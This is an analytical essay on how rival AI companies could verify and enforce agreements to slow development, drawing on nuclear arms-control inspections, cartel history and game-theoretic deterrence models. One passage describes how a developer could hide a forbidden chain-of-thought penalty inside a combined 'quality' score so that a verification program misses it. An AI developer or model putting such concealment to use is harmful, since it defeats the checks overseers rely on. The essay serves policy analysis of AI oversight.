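One long-range missile can carry several nuclear warheads, and inspecting them closely could reveal details of their design. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and was the first treaty to verify actual warhead numbers, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. The earlier START I treaty counted every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads.

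In a New START inspection, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile at a base carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The host then opened the front of the missile and put soft covers over the warheads. Inspectors could count the objects under the covers without seeing their technical features, as the chief US negotiator explains in *The New START Verification Regime* (Gottemoeller, 2020). Each missile also carried a unique identifier, which made it harder to pass one missile off as another. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed missiles and bombers.

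New START ended because relations between the United States and Russia collapsed. Russia suspended American inspections on 9 August 2022, saying that the United States had obstructed Russian ones, and none took place afterwards, SpaceWar reports. Six months later Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. Without inspections, the United States was less certain whether Russia was complying. It could conclude only that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, according to a US assessment quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

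In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year, but without verification. The United States hadn't replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The soft covers had solved the problem of secrecy, but either side could still stop admitting inspectors.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

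During the 1980s, Argentina and Brazil revealed that they had secretly learned to enrich uranium, which can then fuel a reactor or, if enriched further, a bomb. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After both countries returned to civilian rule, their presidents visited each other's enrichment sites, and in 1991 they created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

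ABACC borrows most of its inspectors from Brazil's and Argentina's nuclear institutions. Brazilians inspect Argentine facilities and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones, comparing each plant's records with the nuclear material there. Because the inspectors come from the rival country, they have strong reason to be thorough. Under an agreement signed on 13 December 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites worldwide, also checks both countries and reaches its own conclusions.

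ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspection agency, is probably the closest precedent for two AI companies inspecting each other, and it too had to accommodate commercial secrets. Brazil regarded its enrichment centrifuges as valuable technology and hid them behind panels. In 2004 it refused to let IAEA inspectors see them in full. Brazil and the IAEA eventually agreed that inspectors could see the pipes and connections around the machines. This was workable because inspectors can measure how much uranium enters and leaves a plant, whereas nobody can measure training methods in the same way.

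The two countries had also become much friendlier by 1991. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be seriously open to a deal before it makes sense to work out how to enforce one. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want more restraint, but they still compete for the same customers and researchers.

### A yes-or-no answer about a warhead

If countries agree to dismantle warheads, inspectors will want to know that a sealed container holds a real one. They could measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal secrets about its design. An information barrier is meant to prevent this by keeping the detector and a simple computer inside a closed box that shows the inspector only a green or red light.

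The computer might check whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium's isotope mix is typical of weapons, and whether its mass exceeds an agreed minimum. American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on this approach from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together. The usual dispute over who builds the device arises here too.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret measurements. The inspector sends neutrons through the object being tested and through a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. Detectors behind each object count the neutrons that get through.

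Suppose 300 neutrons pass through a real warhead at one point and 700 at another. Those figures are secret, so the host loads the two detectors beforehand with hidden starting counts of 700 and 300. After the test, both read 1,000. Apart from small random variations, a real warhead gives the same total at every point, which reveals nothing about its design. A fake lets through different numbers of neutrons, so its totals are uneven.

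The host could try to choose starting counts that make a fake look real. To guard against this, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors to use on the reference warhead and which on the object being tested. A host who rigs one set has a 50% chance of being caught in each round, and about a 97% chance over five rounds. The method still requires a genuine reference warhead, and no treaty has yet used an information barrier to verify warheads.

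The nearest equivalent for AI would be a program in a secure enclave that checks B's training code and outputs only "pass" or "fail". Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* suggests several claims that such tools might prove, such as that a group of chips is being used only to answer prompts, or that training follows "some agreed training code and data". Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification tools, so it has an interest in their success.

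A problem with the claim about agreed code is that someone has to read the code before agreeing to it. If A reads it, A learns B's secrets before verification starts. A and B would instead have to agree on a general rule, such as "never penalise a model for its chain of thought", and on a program that can detect a breach of that rule in code A has never seen.

That program would be hard to write because B can code the same penalty in many ways. B could, for example, have a second model read the chain of thought and include the penalty in a single score for "quality". B can't disguise the mix of isotopes in a piece of plutonium by describing it differently, so a green light about training code would be much less convincing than one about plutonium.

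### Anthrax and a radar

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and banned a whole class of weapons, but had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then greatly expanded its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some of the work took place in institutes that also did civilian research.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president admitted to the programme in 1992, 17 years after the ban on such weapons took effect.

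Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it feared inspections would expose its biological defence work and its drug companies' trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* that inspectors have to look more closely when permitted and forbidden uses are hard to tell apart, and that they see more unrelated secrets when the technology is part of many other activities. Both conditions make a technology harder to control, and both apply to biology and AI.

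The Krasnoyarsk radar was much easier to see. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union could build new early-warning radars only along the edge of their territory, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction deep inside Siberia, pointing across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space. Members of the US Congress toured the unfinished site in 1987, but the Soviet foreign minister didn't concede that it broke the treaty until October 1989.

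In that case, finding the evidence was easier than agreeing on what it showed. The two sides spent six years arguing about what the building was for, and nobody had the authority to decide. A and B could have the same kind of argument if B started a large job in December and called it further training of an old model.

### What carries over to AI

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) argues that, with enough preparation, the main problems in verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have already managed. He focuses on treaties that limit large training runs, with the AI chips themselves helping to verify compliance. Baker wrote the study mainly as an independent contractor working with OpenAI's policy research team, and later led the report on six layers of evidence.

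States have revealed a surprising amount about their nuclear programs. Nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Inspectors have worked close to secret centrifuges and missiles. In 1998 the IAEA reported no substantiated case since 1970 in which it had leaked confidential inspection data. This record is encouraging for AI companies whose main worry about evaluators is leaks.

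Baker also finds that the strongest verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. These systems developed gradually from weaker ones. The IAEA at first inspected only research reactors and later covered all the nuclear facilities a state declared. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed that Iraq had nearly built a bomb without IAEA inspectors noticing, many states gave the agency more power to look for undeclared sites. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that would be easy to expand, while engineers develop ways to check chips without exposing what is on them.

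The record is less reassuring than it seems, because few states have tested the strongest verification systems. Iran is the only one known to have pursued nuclear weapons while under the IAEA's expanded rules. Baker also points out that uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can detect, while AI training has no obvious equivalent, and that nuclear inspectors have never had to find a breach by examining software.

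The strongest objection is that AI secrets can be easy to pass on and quick to use. A researcher at A who learned that B's latest improvement came from presenting its training data in a certain order could try the idea that week, whereas a country that learned something about a missile at Votkinsk would still have needed factories, materials and years of work to use it. The idea might fit in one sentence, which no search at the door would find. A few such sentences could wipe out a lead of several months.

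The risk of exposing secrets is much smaller for some promises than for others. To verify a delay in pretraining, a monitor mainly needs to know which chips B is using, when it is using them and for what type of work. A would learn something about B's plans and the size of its data centres, but the check could leave out the training data and method, much as New START's inspectors counted warheads without seeing their design. Anthropic's 14-day bar is harder to check because the staff requests that a monitor has to read may describe the company's latest research. An agreement to restrict particular training methods is the hardest to check because the monitor would need to see the very methods the company wants to keep secret.

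A missile designer's secrets can stay valuable for decades, but an AI company's training method may lose much of its value within a year or so because rivals are so close behind. B could therefore publish hashes of its code and logs now and promise to show the files to A's nominee in 12 months, when they would give away much less. The inspection would come too late to stop a breach, but B would know when deciding whether to cheat that A's nominee would eventually see the records.

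## Whether detection deters when only the parties can punish

An inspection in 12 months deters company B from breaking the agreement only if company A can then respond in a way B wants to avoid. A can't fine B, and a court might treat their agreement as illegal, but A can stop cooperating. Whether that threat is enough depends on how much B values A's future restraint and whether B will still need it when A discovers the violation.

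### The threat to end the agreement

In the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, each company gets 3 if both keep their promises (R), 1 if both break them (P), and 5 if only it breaks its promises (T). Suppose they play this game repeatedly with no fixed end, and both keep their promises until one detects a breach, after which both break them for good.

How much this threat matters depends on δ, the weight a company puts on the next round. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 today. A company may discount the future because it is impatient or because it doubts there will be a next round.

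If B cheats for one round, it gains T − R, or 2, straight away. With probability *q*, A detects the breach, and B then loses R − P, also 2, in every later round. At δ = 0.9, all those later losses are worth 18 today. B does better to keep its promise if

*q* × δ(R − P) / (1 − δ) ≥ T − R

which rearranges to

*q* ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / [δ(R − P)]

B faces the same choice after each undetected round of cheating, so if cheating for one round doesn't benefit B, cheating for longer doesn't either. With these payoffs, *q* has to be at least 0.11 to deter B if δ is 0.9, and at least 0.67 if δ is 0.6. If δ is below 0.5, even certain detection won't deter B.

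Slow reporting makes the condition harder to meet. If δ is 0.9 from one month to the next but evaluators report only every three months, δ from one report to the next is about 0.73. Each report then needs a 37% chance of exposing a breach.

The threat also works only if the agreement is open-ended. If A and B both know that it ends after a single six-week delay, A has no further cooperation to withdraw if B cheats. Even a series of delays can fail if it has a known last round. Neither company can punish cheating in that round, so both will cheat, which leaves them no reason to comply in the round before, and so on back to the first. In this respect Anthropic's 14-day bar, which applies after every new frontier model, is a better basis for mutual restraint than its one-off delay in pretraining, although a breach of the bar is much harder to detect.

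### When cheating wins the race

The calculation assumes that B will still care what A does after the breach is discovered. That may be false if early training gives B a lead A can't close.

With δ still at 0.9, permanent joint restraint is worth 30 to B. If each round of cheating also gives B a 20% chance of a decisive lead worth 60, and A can't respond in time once B has it, the expected gain from cheating is the usual 2 plus 0.9 × 0.2 × (60 − 30), or 7.4. A's threat, worth 18, matters only in the 80% of cases where B hasn't already won, which reduces it to 14.4. To deter B, the detection probability therefore has to be at least 7.4/14.4, or about 0.51.

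| Chance that a round of cheating wins a decisive lead | Detection probability needed per round |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.51 |
| 30% | 0.80 |
| 40% | Even certain detection is not enough |

Fully automated AI research would push companies down this table. The podcaster Luisa Rodriguez (2026) points out that a company pausing for a month today falls about a month behind. If its rival's AI could do all the work of AI research, the rival might make several months' progress in that time and keep getting faster. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for each day its human researchers work. Three days of an agent's work may be worth much less than three days of a researcher's, so this doesn't show that a decisive lead is close.

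Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, analyse the same danger between states. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and assume that any detected breach leads to an unrestricted race. Losing the race and an AI catastrophe both count as 0. Cooperation is then stable if

*V* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1

Here *V* is the value of winning, *d* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and *w* is the chance that whoever cheats first wins. In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, so the agreement holds as long as the first to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection could keep that chance close to 50%, because the other side would start racing almost immediately.

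The result is sensitive to the value of winning. If it rises to 2, the limit falls to 56%. A higher risk of catastrophe works the other way. By their inequality, once the risk exceeds one in three, cheating doesn't pay in the original example even for a side that is sure to win. (Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at two in three, but that doesn't follow from their formula.)

They acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe is unrealistic. This assumption is even less realistic for companies, since the loser of a commercial race may still have a good business. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in the original example falls from 74% to about 68%.

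### Punishing companies that kept their promises

A also has to decide what to do about alarms that may be false. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem for a cartel whose members can't see each other's output. They all see the market price, but a low price might mean somebody is secretly overproducing or only that demand is weak. In their model, the members agree to start a price war whenever the price falls below a certain level, and to resume cooperation after a fixed time.

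Nobody in the model cheats, because the threat of a price war deters them. The members can therefore infer that weak demand caused any price war, but they have to fight it anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they excused low prices.

An AI agreement would face the same trade-off. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and that 5% of rounds without a breach produce a false alarm. The table compares two responses to an alarm, using the same payoffs as before.

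| Response to an alarm | Value of the agreement to each company, compared with racing | Chance of an alarm needed when a company cheats |
|---|---|---|
| End the agreement for good (no false alarms) | 20 | 0.11 |
| End the agreement for good (5% false alarms) | 13.8 | 0.21 |
| Suspend it for four rounds (5% false alarms) | 17.3 | 0.42 |

A permanent response loses almost a third of the agreement's value, because a false alarm will probably end the agreement sooner or later. A four-round suspension keeps most of the value but is a weaker threat, so the monitor has to be twice as good at catching breaches.

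Green and Porter's firms at least all see the same price, but A and B may each have evidence the other has never seen. If an employee secretly tells A that B has started training, and A starts its own run in response, A's breach will look unprovoked to B, which may retaliate in turn.

Private evidence also weakens A's willingness to respond. If A believes that the agreement gives B good reason to comply, it should suspect that the tip is wrong and prefer not to wreck the agreement over it. But if B expects A to dismiss every tip, B can safely cheat. To avoid this, both companies could base their responses on evidence they can both see, such as a public verdict from METR. Such a verdict may be useful even if it is less accurate than A's private evidence, because B can distinguish a response to the verdict from a breach.

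### How cartels police themselves

Cartels are the best-documented case of rivals who must keep an agreement without help from the courts. In 1964 the economist George Stigler argued that their main weakness was secret price cutting. Once a cartel has raised prices, each member can gain by secretly offering discounts. Many economists concluded from this that cartels would inevitably collapse.

Robert Porter's 1983 study of the Joint Executive Committee, an American railway cartel, suggested that price wars might help a cartel survive. In the 1880s the cartel's members carried grain from Chicago to the east coast, and they alternated between cooperating on rates and fighting price wars. Porter interpreted the wars as punishments that kept members to their agreement, much as in his model with Green.

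Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, are more sceptical. They reviewed many cartel studies and concluded that an actual price war, unlike the threat of one, is rarely a sign of success. In their data, railway cartels in the American Midwest lasted only 1.7 years on average, and grain brokers learned to store their goods in Chicago until the next breakdown. The economist Paul MacAvoy had argued in 1965 that these cartels failed because they couldn't stop their members from cheating. Levenstein and Suslow think later researchers lost sight of this point.

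In the studies Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, the average cartel lasted about five years, though many broke up within a year and some survived for decades. They also examined 50 episodes of cooperation in 19 industries. New competitors ended just over a third of these episodes, bargaining problems about a quarter, and cheating fewer than one in ten.

This is encouraging, but cheating could still be a serious problem. Earlier surveys attributed between a quarter and 59% of cartel break-ups to cheating and internal disagreements combined. Historians also know most about cartels that lasted long enough to leave records or attract prosecutors. Industries in which cheating was impossible to control may never have had a cartel that lasted that long.

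### Fourteen sugar refiners

The Sugar Institute shows how much work it can take to make cheating visible. Fourteen firms with nearly all of America's cane sugar refining capacity founded it in December 1927. *Rules, Communication and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) reconstructs how it worked from more than 500 pages of notes that an executive at one of the firms took on its meetings.

The Institute made its members announce their prices publicly and banned practices that could hide a discount, but it didn't set prices or market shares. A refiner could, for example, send a favoured customer good sugar and bill it as water-damaged, so the Institute required details of every sale of damaged sugar, including the amount, place, reason and price.

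Anthropic's exemption for safety research during its 14-day bar creates a similar opportunity for mislabelling. A comparable rule would require the company to report the size and purpose of each exempt job. The refiners refused to deliver sugar by barge to large buyers in Buffalo, though barges suited the buyers better, because barge deliveries might have concealed discounts. AI companies might similarly have to give up some valuable safety research because it looks too much like forbidden work.

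The refiners used weekly meetings to announce actions that others might mistake for cheating, and an accused firm could defend itself there. An AI developer could similarly tell its rivals in advance about a large computing job, so that they would not mistake it for the training run it had promised to delay.

The refiners also punished one another less than the theory predicts. According to Genesove and Mullin, they usually let occasional cheating pass and matched open or persistent violations in kind. Only massive cheating provoked a harsh response. Their margins rose by 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds when the Institute began, so the system gave them at least part of what they wanted. It lasted until 1936, when the Supreme Court ruled its practices illegal.

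### Reporting sales to a competitor

Some cartels relied on figures their members reported about themselves. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes a cartel that five producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, formed in the early 1990s. Each firm sent its monthly sales to an executive at Ajinomoto, one of the members, who compiled a scorecard for everyone. A firm that sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from firms that had sold less than theirs.

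That gave every member a reason to under-report, and Ajinomoto itself hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors. The cartel was still largely successful. A citric acid cartel used a similar system with independent Swiss auditors, and its members kept very close to their planned production.

Harrington and Skrzypacz explain why firms might tell the truth even when reporting high sales costs them money. If everyone knew the industry's total sales, a false report would make the firms' reports add up to the wrong total. The other firms wouldn't know who had lied, but they could all stop cooperating. Firms are actually uncertain about the total, but Harrington and Skrzypacz show that honest reporting is still possible if demand doesn't vary too much. AI companies could try something similar with computing power if chipmakers published the total number of chips they had sold to those companies.

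Compensation also seems to work better than price wars. In an earlier model, Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) found that a cartel couldn't sustain itself by punishing all members equally, but could by making firms that sold more than their quota pay those that sold less. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow 2011) found that cartels with a plan for compensating members were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to break up. The link between retaliation and breakup may partly be reverse causation, because a cartel that is already failing has more cheating to punish.

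Exchanging reports can help even if the truth comes out later. *Facilitating collusion by exchanging non-verifiable sales reports (2015)* shows that the exchange lets firms correct unexpected changes in market share without a price war. A and B could therefore exchange monthly figures on their computing use and check them when they open their records a year later. If B turned out to have exceeded its limit by 10% in one quarter, it could accept a limit 10% lower in another.

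### Why AI is a harder case

A cartel member that cheats usually gains some sales, and it can repay its rivals by buying their products or selling less next year. An AI developer can't give back what it learned from a forbidden training run. It could sit out part of the next round, but a rival may still never catch up.

Cartels also get more practice than AI developers would. The refiners met every week and set prices constantly, so they could learn from their mistakes and change their rules. Levenstein and Suslow report that Swedish brewers negotiated for about a decade, mostly without success, before forming a cartel in 1894, and that the one they formed in 1906 lasted 50 years. Developers start big pretraining runs only occasionally, and may not have decades to improve their agreement.

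The punishment also differs, because a price war gives customers cheaper sugar while a renewed AI race could endanger the public. But some AI developers want restraint for its own sake, so they need less of a threat than the sugar refiners, who wanted it only for the money.

### The punishments within reach

A's most obvious response to a breach is to resume its own training. If A keeps its response proportionate, for instance by starting its next run three weeks early after B did the same, it can recover lost ground without destroying the agreement. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that an offender could win back trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections.

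A threat to resume the race has to be believable. Suppose A thinks an all-out race is so dangerous that it values one at −5, and values holding back while B goes ahead at 0. A would then rather hold back, so B has little to fear from cheating. The companies most worried about AI may therefore make the least convincing threats. If a race does resume, it could move very fast. Aarne and Petrie warn that an agreement based only on verification leaves the parties with large stocks of chips, which they could switch to forbidden work at once.

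Publicizing a breach harms A much less. In an essay that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that thousands of candidates have come to Anthropic, many because of some responsible practice. He asks those who accept jobs to explain their choice to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that some candidates name a practice only to fit in. If Amodei is right, a public breach could make it harder for B to hire researchers. It could also make hiring easier if ambitious researchers want to work wherever progress is fastest.

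Customers are less likely to help. Large companies such as Coca-Cola and Procter & Gamble bought from the citric acid and vitamin cartels and presumably had the knowledge and bargaining power to resist, but Levenstein and Suslow found that such customers rarely used their resources to break up the cartels that overcharged them. Customers of an AI company that broke a promise to slow down would have even less reason to complain, because they might get a better model sooner.

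A and B could make punishment more certain if each deposited money in advance and lost it for cheating. The International Steel Agreement of 1926, which Harrington and Skrzypacz describe, is a partial precedent. A country that exceeded its quota paid $4 for each extra ton into a common fund, and a country that fell short received $2 a ton from it.

A deposit is most useful when the threat to end the agreement is weak. Suppose δ is 0.6 and A has a 30% chance of detecting a breach. By cheating, B gains 2 immediately and expects to lose only 0.9 later. A deposit that B would lose one round after a detected breach has to be worth about 6.1 to cover the difference, roughly twice what B gets from a round of joint restraint.

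Somebody still has to decide when B loses its deposit. A and B could instruct the bank to follow the decision of a panel that includes evaluators nominated by each side. The forfeited money should go to a cause that neither company controls, because A would have a reason to make false accusations if it received B's deposit. If each round carried a 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest company would lose about 0.3 a round on average, a tenth of what it gets from joint restraint. No affordable deposit would deter a company that expected to win a decisive lead.

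States can also threaten sabotage, which is a more drastic punishment. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first through cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking data centres. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction". Unlike the other punishments, sabotage can take away the lead itself if it comes in time. But a false alarm could start a war, and a state might hide its data centres to protect them, which would make any agreement harder to verify. Companies can't lawfully threaten sabotage.

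### Safety rules that depend on a rival

Some companies have written a form of retaliation into their own safety policies. Rodriguez notes that in 2025 OpenAI changed its framework to say that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's February 2026 policy also depends on its rivals. Transformer reported that the company no longer promises to pause unless it has a significant lead over them.

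OpenAI's clause could deter rivals from releasing a dangerous model, because they couldn't count on OpenAI's restraint if they did. The trigger is fairly easy to observe because a release is public, though outsiders may not be able to judge the safeguards behind it. A company that would rather be careful if others are careful has good reason not to promise unconditional restraint.

The clause works poorly as a punishment, though. If OpenAI weakens its safeguards because xAI has released a dangerous model, much of the added risk falls on the public, and xAI may not have promised anything. OpenAI alone decides whether to use the clause, so it could use a competitor's release as an excuse for something it already wanted to do. When it introduced the clause, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. Those conditions make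 abuse easier to notice, but they don't let anyone else take part in the decision.

Anthropic's condition is even less like retaliation, because it depends on how close its competitors are, not on whether they have done anything wrong. If a rival caught up through honest research and with excellent safeguards, Anthropic's promise to pause would no longer apply. The condition protects Anthropic from falling behind, but it gives rivals no reason to slow down and may even give them a reason to catch up.

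If several companies have clauses like these, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their policies in turn. To support an agreement, such a clause would need to specify the act that triggers it, let someone other than the company invoking it confirm that the act occurred, limit the response, and specify when the original rules return.

### Developers outside the agreement

None of these punishments fits a company that never joined, because it hasn't broken a promise. It also benefits from the members' restraint without giving up anything. The sugar refiners had this problem almost immediately. Imports of refined sugar, mostly from Cuba, rose from less than 0.5% of American consumption to 6% in the Institute's first year and almost 15% by 1933. Coca-Cola, the largest buyer, switched entirely to foreign suppliers.

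An outsider could catch up in AI too. Suppose A and B are four months ahead of company C and agree to develop at half their normal speed. If C continues at full speed, it will catch up in eight months. Rodriguez gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 released a model that rivalled the best American ones and reportedly used a fraction of the computing power. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead during it. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and that the United States has ways to manage the risk.

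Bringing C into the agreement would remove that threat but make cheating more tempting. Levenstein and Suslow explain this with a simple model in which *n* equal firms share an industry's profits, and a cheater can take all the profits for one round before the others respond. Even with certain detection, the cartel holds only if δ is at least 1 − 1/*n*. Two firms need a δ of 0.5, while six need 0.83. AI companies don't divide a fixed profit like this, but each additional member makes it harder to monitor everyone and agree on terms.

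A developer that is far ahead may also prefer to stay out of an agreement. In Aarne and Petrie's model, when winning is worth 1.5, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would join only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%. The others could offer it concessions, such as letting it keep part of its lead.

If C still refuses, A and B could agree in advance on how close C may get to them before they speed up again. That would protect them from being overtaken, and if they based the limit on public test results, neither would mistake the other's acceleration for cheating. But it would let C end the slowdown by making progress, whether or not A and B had finished their safety work.
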